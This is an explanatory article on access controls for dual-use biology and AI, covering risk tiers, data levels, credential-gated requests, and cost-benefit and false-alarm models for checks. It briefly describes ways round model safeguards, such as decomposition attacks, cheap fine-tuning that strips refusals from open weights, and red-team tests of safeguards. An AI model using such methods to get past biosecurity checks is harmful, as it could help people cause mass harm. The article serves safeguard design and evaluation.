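# Access controls for dual-use science: matching rate limits, identity checks and human review to risk

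## What dual-use science is and which access controls are meant

Dual-use science is research, knowledge or technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Biology has a great deal of it. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the AI company Anthropic uses two examples to explain why it finds helpful and harmful biology hard to tell apart. The first is live vaccines, which contain a living, usually weakened, form of a germ. Vaccine makers have to grow the germ, but so does someone who wants to spread the disease, and the lab work can look much the same. The second is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to exploit this ambiguity by making a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

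Access controls determine who may use a dual-use resource and on what conditions. They fall between a ban, which would prevent benefits such as vaccines, and unrestricted access. The life sciences already use such controls. Researchers who want human genome data generally have to meet strict criteria, and users of GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, must provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, uses these arrangements as a pattern for AI. It calls the approach managed access, meaning that only users who meet stated conditions get the tool or dataset.

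### Where a control can sit

The most obvious thing to control is the AI model itself. It may be a biological AI tool, which learns from biological data to predict or design things such as proteins and genomes, or a general language model of the kind behind chatbots. Both consist of code, training data and weights, the numbers that training produces. Carter and Butchello explain what releasing each part allows. The code alone lets other scientists judge the method. Code and data together let a competent team with enough computing power train an equivalent model, and code and weights together are the finished model. So a developer can publish the code for peer review and withhold the data and weights to keep control of the capability.

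Whoever holds scarce data has some control over the models that need it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) builds on this and proposes Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter conditions for more hazardous data. Qualified researchers would work on the riskiest data inside monitored computing environments, with a further check on anything that leaves.

A developer can also leave the model broadly available and control individual requests. Other controls apply to physical services, because a design can do harm only once someone makes it. Companies that synthesise DNA to order can compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and verify the customer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes this screening as a critical chokepoint, but at the time no law required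 it and some companies did not screen. It also suggests licences or security audits for "cloud labs", automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

No single party controls all these points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assigns the training data and weights to developers, the running of models to cloud companies, and legal enforcement to regulators, and finds a gap at each. For instance, cloud companies verify customers inconsistently, and regulators have no binding verification regime for either DNA synthesis or access to models.

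### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Most of these controls depend on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or a platform controls. Users reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they receive the model's answers but not the model itself. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the host can therefore monitor use, cap it, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, cut off a user, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

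Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all those powers over that copy. The new holder can also retrain it to stop refusing. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could neither add protections to its own open-weight models nor revoke access to them after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) assigns identity checks and usage monitoring to the platforms that distribute such models and the firms that build services with them, but these measures can do little about a copy already on somebody's own machine.

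Carter and Butchello would let a developer who hosts a tool ask less of its users than one who gives out the tool's weights, because a host can monitor how the tool is used. Access to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, already works roughly this way. Anyone can use a hosted version, while the weights go to people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

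Carter and Butchello argue that hosting a model can widen access to it, since running a downloaded model takes computing power and technical skill that many biologists lack. They have a point, but hosting costs money that a small academic group may not have, and a scientist who needs to inspect a model, alter it or keep data private may need the weights. Toh and Jain count reproducible research and independent auditing among the benefits of open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had safeguards of any kind.

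### The four controls

Access tiers sort tools, datasets or requests by risk and attach stricter conditions to the riskier ones. They are meant to keep the most dangerous capabilities from unvetted people without placing the same burden on lower-risk uses.

A rate limit caps how much one account may use a service in a given time. It is meant to stop bulk use, such as trying variations of a forbidden question until one gets through, or collecting enough answers to copy the model. A rate limit can apply to users who are not under suspicion, unlike the "throttling" on the Frontier Model Forum's list, in which the service secretly slows or degrades its answers to a user it already suspects.

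Identity and institutional checks aim to stop impostors and anonymous users, and to make sure someone can be held to account if things go wrong. Identity proofing confirms that a person is who they say they are, for example through an official document or a video call. With institutional vouching, a university, company or other body confirms the researcher and takes responsibility for them.

A human review point is a step that cannot go ahead until a person has approved it. It is meant for questions that software judges badly, such as whether a project plan makes sense or whether an odd request has an innocent explanation. At DNA synthesis companies, staff already check orders that software has flagged as near matches to a controlled pathogen. A reviewer can also approve people whom an automatic rule would turn away. One expert whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted a human in the loop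 because standard signs of legitimacy favour scientists at rich, established institutions.

These controls can make two kinds of error. They can let a dangerous user or request through, or they can produce a false positive by wrongly treating a legitimate user or request as dangerous. For example, a filter might block a student's question about immunity, or a service might treat a genuine researcher as dangerous because its staff have never heard of the researcher's small company. Tightening a control usually reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

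How much the first error matters depends on uplift, the extra ability a tool gives someone beyond what they could do without it. If a search engine supplies the same answer, the uplift is close to zero and blocking the answer protects nobody. Researchers try to measure uplift by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports one such trial, in which ten chemists with doctorates worked on a chemical-weapons scenario, seven with the model and three without it. The group with the model did significantly better. The sample was small, and the trial tested plans, not laboratory work.

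A control is risk-proportionate when its strictness matches the harm that misuse could do. Under Toh and Jain's rule, access to a system should be narrower and more conditional the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful the system is. Locking down tools that pose little risk violates this rule as much as releasing each new capability to everyone does. The rule is hard to apply because it requires estimating how much risk a given tool carries and how much a given check removes.

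### Checking the user and checking the content

Identity checks are used to verify who is making a request, while classifiers are automated systems that sort requests or outputs into allowed and restricted based on their content. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy puts user verification under "access control" and classifiers under monitoring, but the categories sometimes overlap. For example, monitoring includes a technique that makes certain answers available only to verified researchers.

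A passport can show a user's name but not their intent, and *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse the right biology questions, adds that people can share or fake credentials. A classifier often cannot determine a request's purpose from its wording. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users may get past a classifier by breaking a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts, and classifiers may also block many legitimate scientific queries.

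It makes sense to check both the user and the request, as DNA synthesis companies do when they screen the customer and the sequence. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* shows how this combination could work for a language model. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 test prompts by hand. A model should refuse 249 of them whoever asks, because the information is too dangerous. Another 149 cover dual-use research, which a model should explain to verified researchers but not to the general public. A user check is worthwhile only for questions like those in this second group.

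### How the idea developed

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, made the case for treating AI users differently according to who they are. He argued that language models mainly make existing knowledge easier to reach, which helps people with modest skills, while biological design tools extend what the most skilled can do. He thought it acceptable to remove dangerous abilities altogether from a chatbot open to the general public, but not from an AI laboratory assistant, whose users may have good reason to want them. Influenza researchers, for example, need to build the virus from its genome to improve vaccines. He proposed that such users authenticate themselves and show that their institution has reviewed the safety of the work before the assistant answers questions about controlled pathogens.

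Sandbrink expected access controls to work best against opportunists of moderate skill. Experts with resources either already have legitimate access or can find a way around the controls, so he put more trust in intelligence work, policing and norms against biological weapons to stop them.

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided access review into a policy on uses and a policy on users in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Under the use policy, an applicant submits a statement of intended use, much as a university scientist submits a protocol for approval, and the developer then monitors whether the account's activity matches it. A sudden jump in volume would be a warning sign. The user policy borrows from know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to identify customers and watch for suspicious activity. A developer might ask for government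 identification, check lists of known terrorists and review the applicant's past queries. The paper also describes a design that checks permission only when a request involves a dual-use capability, so most people would never encounter the check. It calls the whole field "still an emerging area".

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy followed in July 2025. It classifies user verification as an experimental or proposed technique, whereas training models to refuse and automatically monitoring their use were already common. The drawbacks it lists are broadly those disputed later: verification adds friction, raises privacy concerns, can be defeated with stolen identities and may shut out legitimate users who wish to stay anonymous.

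### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. It judged that the underlying model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below its threshold for novel biological weapons, the point at which an AI can substitute for the few world-class specialists such a project would need. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

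Part of the evidence came from a harmless exercise on protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant-disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in language models and used the new model. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to settle much, and a plan on paper is not yet a working result, but the results still deserve attention. In a separate test, Anthropic found that its new models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell, although it had not trained them for the task.

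These findings did not fit Sandbrink's division, because a general language model now seemed able to help well-resourced experts, whom he had expected access controls to stop least reliably. Anthropic still used access controls, offering one model in two forms. Fable 5 was open to everyone, with almost all biology blocked at launch. Mythos 5 was limited to a small number of vetted partners, with safeguards lifted in the fields they work in. Selected biologists were to get access later. Anthropic kept the two forms for the successor model, whose *System Card* (2026) appeared on 1 September.

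## Expert proposals for sorting tools, data and requests by risk

Anthropic's two forms of one model are in effect two tiers. Researchers outside the companies have proposed finer scales, but they disagree about what to sort. Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts the data used to train such tools. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, sorts the requests sent to a language model.

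All three schemes rest mainly on expert judgement. None of the authors measured how much misuse their scheme would prevent, and they probably couldn't have, because attempts to make biological weapons are rare and mostly secret.

### Tools: four risk levels

Carter and Butchello began with six interviews with people who had set up managed access, or considered it, for their own tools or databases. They then interviewed 15 more experts and discussed a draft at an online workshop in September 2025. The interviews are good evidence that developers lack guidance, but much weaker evidence that the resulting four levels are in the right places. The organisations in the case studies believed that their resources carried some biosecurity risk, but many had reached that view ad hoc. One team at a US national laboratory had built a detailed simulation of how epidemics would spread in the United States.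 It avoided the problem only because its government sponsor told it to restrict the model, and the team thought the decision would otherwise have been much harder.

Ideally, a developer would assess a tool together with people who know how weapons programmes work, where they get stuck and who might attempt one. Few developers can call on such people, so Carter and Butchello offer a shortcut. The developer finds the tool's type in a list of eight, adapted from an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, and considers how far the tool could bring about the kinds of misuse listed there. Three further factors can raise the level:

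- The developer used new experimental data, not just public data. Good data on pathogens is scarce, so a tool with its own supply may do things that no other tool can.
- The tool can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature, especially if experiments have confirmed that they work.
- The tool works across a wide range of organisms.

The conditions of access then depend on the level and on whether the user gets the full model or only queries it through an API.

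| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences from many forms of life, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
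| 4, high | A model of high-risk pathogen genomes, validated with new experimental data on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

Above the lowest level, an API user meets the conditions that would apply to downloading a model one level down. The conditions are looser because the host can oversee how the model is used. Several interviewees thought that even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of a user's queries could reveal unusual use. But Carter and Butchello say that many oversight methods are underdeveloped, so the looser conditions partly depend on monitoring that developers have yet to build.

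The table's level 3 example is a tool for designing variants of adeno-associated virus that escape antibodies. Gene therapists use this virus, which is not known to cause disease, to carry replacement genes into patients' cells. Many people already have antibodies against it, and these can stop the treatment from working. The same ability would be alarming in a tool for dangerous viruses, but Carter and Butchello rate this tool as medium because its ability probably would not transfer to them.

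If a university group hosted the tool, a gene-therapy researcher could use it after the group checked their contact details and institutional affiliation. If the researcher wanted the weights, the group would also verify their identity more rigorously, look for signs that they belong to the scientific community, and have them agree to a licence that forbids passing the model on. If the group then extended the tool to several human pathogens and validated it with new laboratory data, the tool would move to level 4. API users would then need a reason for access, and anyone who wanted the weights would have to document a particular project.

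The framework is less clear about how a developer should handle a borderline tool. The three factors "may warrant" a higher level, but Carter and Butchello give no thresholds or weights for them. Their level 2 example is highly generalisable, which favours a higher level, but it has no experimental validation, which evidently outweighs that. Two careful developers could put the same tool on different levels. A month after the framework appeared, Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, wrote in a post for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) that the organisation would next define a clear set of risk tiers and help develop a platform to demonstrate managed access. The four levels are therefore best read as a draft.

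A tool's level can also rise after its release. Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life, resembles the level 2 example. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that scientists later used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs proved viable in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, but experimental proof of novel designs can raise a tool's level. Carter and Butchello advise developers to consider risk before training a tool and to revisit the assessment over time. A higher level would come too late to restrict access to Evo 2, because its weights are already public.

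Under the scheme, academic developers would also have to do work that their employers may not reward. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), whose author sits on university promotion committees, reports that these committees took years to recognise open-source software and that most still would not count a managed release as a contribution. Many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that simple registration for level 2 tools would be little burden to users, but the developer has to keep the registration system running for years, which is hard for a laboratory with little money and high staff turnover. Levels 3 and 4 also need people who can judge applications. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms, and without that money the higher levels look unrealistic for many university groups.

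### Data: five Biosecurity Data Levels

Restricting data could affect models that nobody has built yet. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological AI tools to keep needing large datasets, because they learn patterns from examples. Code and computing power are widely available, but producing data on how mutations change a virus takes money and laboratory skill.

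*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for such data. The levels are numbered like laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a related article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), argues for restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving almost everything else open.

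| Level | What falls in it | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, activity logs, rate limits and a record of the user's stated purpose |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity, hardware security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
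| BDL-3 | Data on what makes viruses from families likely to infect humans transmissible, virulent, able to evade immunity or resistant to treatment | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion than known natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening, and a secure environment with further checks such as facial recognition |

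Each level adds restrictions to those of the level below. Researchers could train a model inside the secure environments at the top two levels, but they could not export its raw weights if the training data was highly hazardous. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records in one such environment, OpenSAFELY. Nobody has shown that the method works for large AI training runs, which would need much more computing power.

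Evidence that pathogen data drives worrying capabilities comes from experiments that withheld viral data from training and from one that added it. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses after its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Some of the researchers who proposed the data levels then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses. It became better at predicting sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, that escape immunity.

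These results support the main premise, since removing the data weakened the models and adding it back restored some of the ability. However, they concern prediction, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the restored ability as modest. They also reveal a difficulty for the proposal, which would cover only newly created data. The further training used 110 harmful human-infecting viruses, and sequences of many such viruses are already public. Yassif argues that trying to withdraw public data would probably fail and would harm public health work, and that most of the data future models will need does not exist yet. That is a reasonable defence, but a scheme limited to new data could slow the growth of dangerous capabilities without removing those that public data already supports.

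The order of the levels also assumes that a genome alone should reveal little about how a virus spreads or causes disease, because cells and organisms are so complex. The proposal therefore ranks data on what a virus does above its bare genetic sequence. It acknowledges that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if large amounts of sequence data turned out to be enough. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) goes further and suggests that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may also add to dangerous capabilities. If so, a narrow scheme would miss some of the data that matters, and a scheme broad enough to include it would restrict much of ordinary biology. BDL-1 is already somewhat broad, since as written it would cover a new sequence of a virus that infects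 tomatoes.

The framework has less explicit backing than some coverage suggested. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed it. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed an earlier appeal to prevent the use of AI for harm such as bioweapons development. That appeal, made after a conference at Asilomar in California, called for a system to control access to data, and the framework's levels are a later attempt to design one.

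*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* pays more attention than the other proposals to how researchers could challenge a decision. It proposes that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules naming the virus families, data types and quantities at each level. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. Carter and Butchello ask for transparent and consistent criteria but set no deadline and describe no appeal process.

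The proposal would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) questions whether this exception would work in time. Scientists shared the first genome of SARS-CoV-2 on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus binds to human cells. Vaccine developers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of this work might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4, and before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, an expert panel would have had to decide whether to release it.

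The genome alone would probably have counted only as BDL-1, so the scheme would not necessarily have stopped vaccine developers from starting. The objection is stronger for the binding and immunity studies that followed. An automatic exemption for every newly discovered human virus would avoid the wait for a panel, but it would open up data on a new pathogen when few people had any immunity to it.

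### Requests: matching questions to credentials

A general language model may answer questions about both recipes and virology, so a single risk level for the whole model suits it poorly. Wybitul proposes leaving the model open and attaching conditions to particular subjects. The paper's main example is asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might well ask this, but someone trying to make a virus evade immunity could also ask it as one innocent-looking step, a tactic Wybitul calls a "decomposition attack".

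Under Wybitul's scheme, experts would sort each field's content into categories and decide what proof a user needs to access each one. As the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether it falls into a restricted category. If it does, the system looks up the user's credentials and either releases the answer or explains which proof is missing. When the classifier is unsure, the system could let the model answer but keep a fuller log and review the output before the user sees it.

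In the paper's example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is low-risk and needs no check. Protocols for CRISPR, a method of editing genes, are moderate-risk and need an identity check. Viral surface proteins are high-risk and need a biosafety certification, such as a government licence to handle dangerous pathogens. That last requirement seems unsuitable, because a computational biologist who designs vaccines may never touch a live virus and so may have no reason to hold such a licence.

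Wybitul's argument is strongest for requests that a model already refuses. If a company adds a check only to those, nobody loses access, because legitimate users can either accept the refusal, as they do now, or prove who they are and get an answer. To stop decomposition attacks, however, the company must also put checks on questions that the model currently answers for everyone, which makes access harder for legitimate users.

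To estimate that burden, Wybitul searched the topics of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for terms related to pathogen biology. About 0.85% matched, so even a crude rule requiring verification for every pathogen question would affect fewer than one conversation in a hundred. The figure is useful to a company, but it doesn't show how unevenly the burden would fall. Most people would never encounter the check, but an infectious-disease researcher would encounter it almost immediately. That may be a single delay for a researcher who can get the credential, but one who can't would be unable to use the model for much of their own subject.

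Wybitul concedes several problems with the proposal. Some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that legitimate work also needs, and classifiers will sometimes flag harmless answers. Relying on certificates that do not exist in every country would exclude qualified people, whom Wybitul suggests approving manually in the meantime. Linking real names to questions also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. No one has tested the proposed ways of sorting answers into these risk categories, and one of them, which would confine each restricted subject to its own module inside the model, exists only in theory.

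### Where the scales disagree

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) ranks capabilities on a fourth scale. It rates gene editing, automated laboratory experiments and the alteration of protein function as high-risk. Rewriting a gene's sequence without changing the protein it encodes is also rated high-risk, because it can help a dangerous sequence evade screening by DNA synthesis companies. Protein design, genetic circuits and drug screening are rated moderate, and data analysis low. The authors call the tiers a heuristic and say context can change them. For example, protein design becomes riskier when the user can also order DNA or let an AI system run the experiments.

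The scales differ most on automated laboratory work. Carter and Butchello list experiment automation as a type of tool, but they assume in their user checks that a tool is purely digital. They say that tools connected to laboratory robots may need additional oversight but don't specify what kind. The data levels would apply to the measurements a robot produces but not to the use of the robot. Wybitul's classifier might receive only a series of routine instructions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* rates the whole activity as high risk because the danger grows with the system's autonomy, even if each step is simple. It recommends that a person authorise the work, that the software run in an isolated environment and that the system log what it does.

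The high rating has some experimental support. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. A lack of practical skill still seemed to hold them back. In separate experiments, a robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by a language model, so robots could supply some of that skill. Assembling DNA is a long way from producing a dangerous virus, but a scheme that covers only digital tools would miss what robots could contribute.

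The new taxonomy looks too strict on gene editing. CRISPR uses a guide molecule to lead an enzyme to the right place in the genome, and AI tools help scientists choose good guides. The taxonomy rates this capability as high because of the harm that could follow if someone applied it to pathogens. Wybitul rates CRISPR protocols as moderate. Under Carter and Butchello's scheme, a tool that only chose guides for editing human cells would probably be at level 1 or 2, and data from such cells would be BDL-0. Most scientists who use these tools are not editing pathogens, and a rule for the whole capability would burden them too.

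Adeno-associated virus, the gene-therapy virus from the NTI example, also changes rank. Carter and Butchello would let an identifiable, legitimate user reach the design tool through an API. But the virus infects people, and BDL-3 covers data on immune evasion in virus families likely to infect people. New data of the kind used to build the tool could therefore end up in a secure research environment, with approval required for each use. The proposed Pathogen Data Board could exempt this virus family, and probably should to avoid obstructing gene therapy.

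Combinations are harder to rank than single items. A general genome model might be rated level 2 and a dataset of viral mutations BDL-3, but someone with both could train a more capable tool than either rating suggests. For this reason, *From capability uplift to capability governance* argues that assessments should consider what data, models and automation can do together, including whether the combination adds speed, scale, access or autonomy. Applying the strictest rating to every component would be simple but would heavily restrict general models that thousands of people use for harmless work.

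The experts disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. Carter and Butchello worry mainly about someone designing a pathogen, Wybitul about someone extracting forbidden knowledge through innocent questions, and the capability taxonomy gives extra weight to anything that defeats screening or removes human oversight. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), which promotes research in the field, contends in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) that developers cannot tell which tools merit managed access until security experts define the specific threats. A statement of who might misuse a tool, and what they would still need to cause harm, would help developers choose a level more than a label such as "medium" would.

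## A cost-benefit model for matching a control to a risk

The experts' scales rank tools, data and requests by danger. To decide whether a particular check is justified, a developer also has to compare the harm the check would prevent with the burden it would place on legitimate users.

Suppose that over a year a service has N legitimate users and M malicious ones. A control stops a share d of the malicious users, whether it blocks them or merely puts them off trying. Each malicious user who gets through causes an expected harm of uH, where u is the uplift, measured here as the extra chance of success that the tool provides, and H is the damage a success would do. On the other side, each legitimate user bears a burden c in time and money. The control also wrongly denies access to a share f of them, who each lose B. The control is worth adding if

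M × d × uH > N × (c + f × B)

Suppose a tool has 100,000 legitimate users and two malicious ones. An identity check stops half of the malicious users, costs each legitimate user $50 in time and trouble, and wrongly turns away 1% of them, who lose $5,000 each. These numbers and the variations below are illustrative. The average cost per legitimate user is $100, half from the check itself and half from wrongful denials, for a total of $10 million. The check stops one malicious user on average, so it is worth imposing only if uH exceeds $10 million. If a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage, the tool would have to raise the attacker's chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points to justify the check.

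### Low-risk and high-risk tools

A tool that predicts whether two proteins interact might raise an attacker's chance of success by one in a million. With the same $10 billion of damage, uH is $10,000, and the identity check costs a thousand times what it saves. A tool that designs dangerous viruses might raise the chance by one in a hundred. That makes uH $100 million, ten times the cost of the check.

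The number of legitimate users matters just as much. If the virus-design tool has only 2,000 legitimate users and still attracts two malicious ones, the identity check costs $200,000 and is worthwhile once uH exceeds that amount. This favours checks on specialised tools, or on the few restricted subjects within a general model, over checks on everyone who uses a popular chatbot.

A control may be better than none and still be the wrong choice, because a weaker one might provide most of the benefit at a much lower cost. The table uses the earlier example of a tool with 100,000 users and adds two alternatives. Simple registration costs each user $5 and wrongly turns away 0.1% of users. Human review of every project costs each user $400, mostly in waiting time, and wrongly turns away 4%.

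| Control (each includes the one above it) | Malicious users stopped | Total cost | Beats no control if uH exceeds | Beats the control above it if uH exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 30% | $1 million | $1.7 million | n/a |
| Identity check | 50% | $10 million | $10 million | $22.5 million |
| Human review of every project | 60% | $60 million | $50 million | $250 million |

At a uH of $15 million, the identity check passes the simple test because it prevents $15 million of harm for $10 million. But registration alone would prevent $9 million of harm for $1 million. The identity check would prevent $6 million more harm than registration but cost $9 million more, so the developer should stop at registration. At a uH of $100 million, the identity check is best. Human review would still be better than doing nothing, but it would add $50 million in costs to prevent another $20 million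 of harm. For the specialised tool with 2,000 users, the step up to human review would cost only $1 million and would be worth taking.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, used nearly the same inequality to judge US aviation security measures against a repeat of the attacks of 11 September 2001. They credited each measure only with the risk it removed on top of the other layers, such as passenger screening and hardened cockpit doors. Since nobody knew how likely an attack was, they calculated how likely it would have to be for each measure to break even. A light barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year for the whole US fleet, and would be worth the money if one attack would otherwise succeed every 200 years. Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and would be worth the money only if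 more than two attacks a year would otherwise succeed.

This break-even method suits access controls because a developer can measure c and f far more easily than uH. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* applied it to an identity check, a proposed rule on the documents people must show at US land borders.

### Rare attackers and false alarms

Malicious users are so rare that even an accurate check will mostly flag legitimate users. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of them malicious, and a check that catches 99% of malicious users and flags 1% of legitimate ones. The check will flag about 10 malicious users and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so roughly one flagged user in a thousand is malicious.

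Security agencies face this problem when they screen their own staff. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A lie detector more accurate than any real polygraph, set to catch eight of the ten, would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. The ratio of innocent people to spies among those flagged depended far more on how common spies were than on the test's accuracy or threshold. The same test works much better on criminal suspects, because perhaps half of them are guilty.

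False alarms also wear down the people who handle them. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that logs a million events a day, about 20 of them traces of real break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 would have to misfire on no more than one innocent event in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it misfired on one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would respond. In the example of a million users, the genuine share is 0.1%.

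The service should therefore check flagged users more closely before denying them access. Denying everyone it flagged would cost 10,000 legitimate users $5,000 each, or $50 million in total. Suppose a second, more thorough check costs $500 per person and is as accurate as the first. Giving it to all million users would cost $500 million, but giving it only to those flagged would cost about $5 million. About 100 legitimate users would still lose access, at a total cost of $500,000, and the service would still stop nearly all the malicious ones. Cheap checks should come first because everyone has to go through them, and only the people they flag need the expensive ones.

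The saving depends on the cheap check catching most malicious users, because only the people it flags go on to the costly check. It also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both tend to flag people at small companies, a genuine researcher at one will probably fail both, and the second check will clear far fewer wrongly flagged people than calculated.

Waiting before investigating is another way to avoid overreacting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. For a scientific service, this could mean investigating an account only after it has triggered several alarms.

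### Two published attempts to quantify control

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives the most detailed published method for estimating the left side of the inequality. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, where a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards on, adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

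The developer first pays a "red team" to attack the safeguards by trying to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and records how long each answer takes. Banning testers would slow the test down, so the developer adds a time penalty whenever a tester would have been banned. A separate team works out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer uses that time to set the penalty.

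These times then go into a model of annual risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) w(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and w(t) describes how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given chance of success. Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and can use five a day, so the work takes 40 days with an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards takes another 80 days, the novice needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and many would-be attackers will have given up by then. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts the risk with no assistant, and compares the difference with the limit.

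This describes d more realistically than a fixed share of users who are stopped, because an identity check rarely makes misuse impossible but does make it harder to try again after a ban. The method leaves out the right side of the inequality. It compares risk with a fixed limit and does not estimate how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users, although Clymer and colleagues warn that overcautious estimates could burden companies unnecessarily.

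The model rests on six assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues say are false but could be made to err on the side of caution:

- Nobody succeeds without spending at least two weeks on the attempt.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
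- Safeguards don't change which requests novices make, or in what order.
- Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

They call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The argument also requires that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices, which may not hold for a model as capable as the one behind Fable 5.

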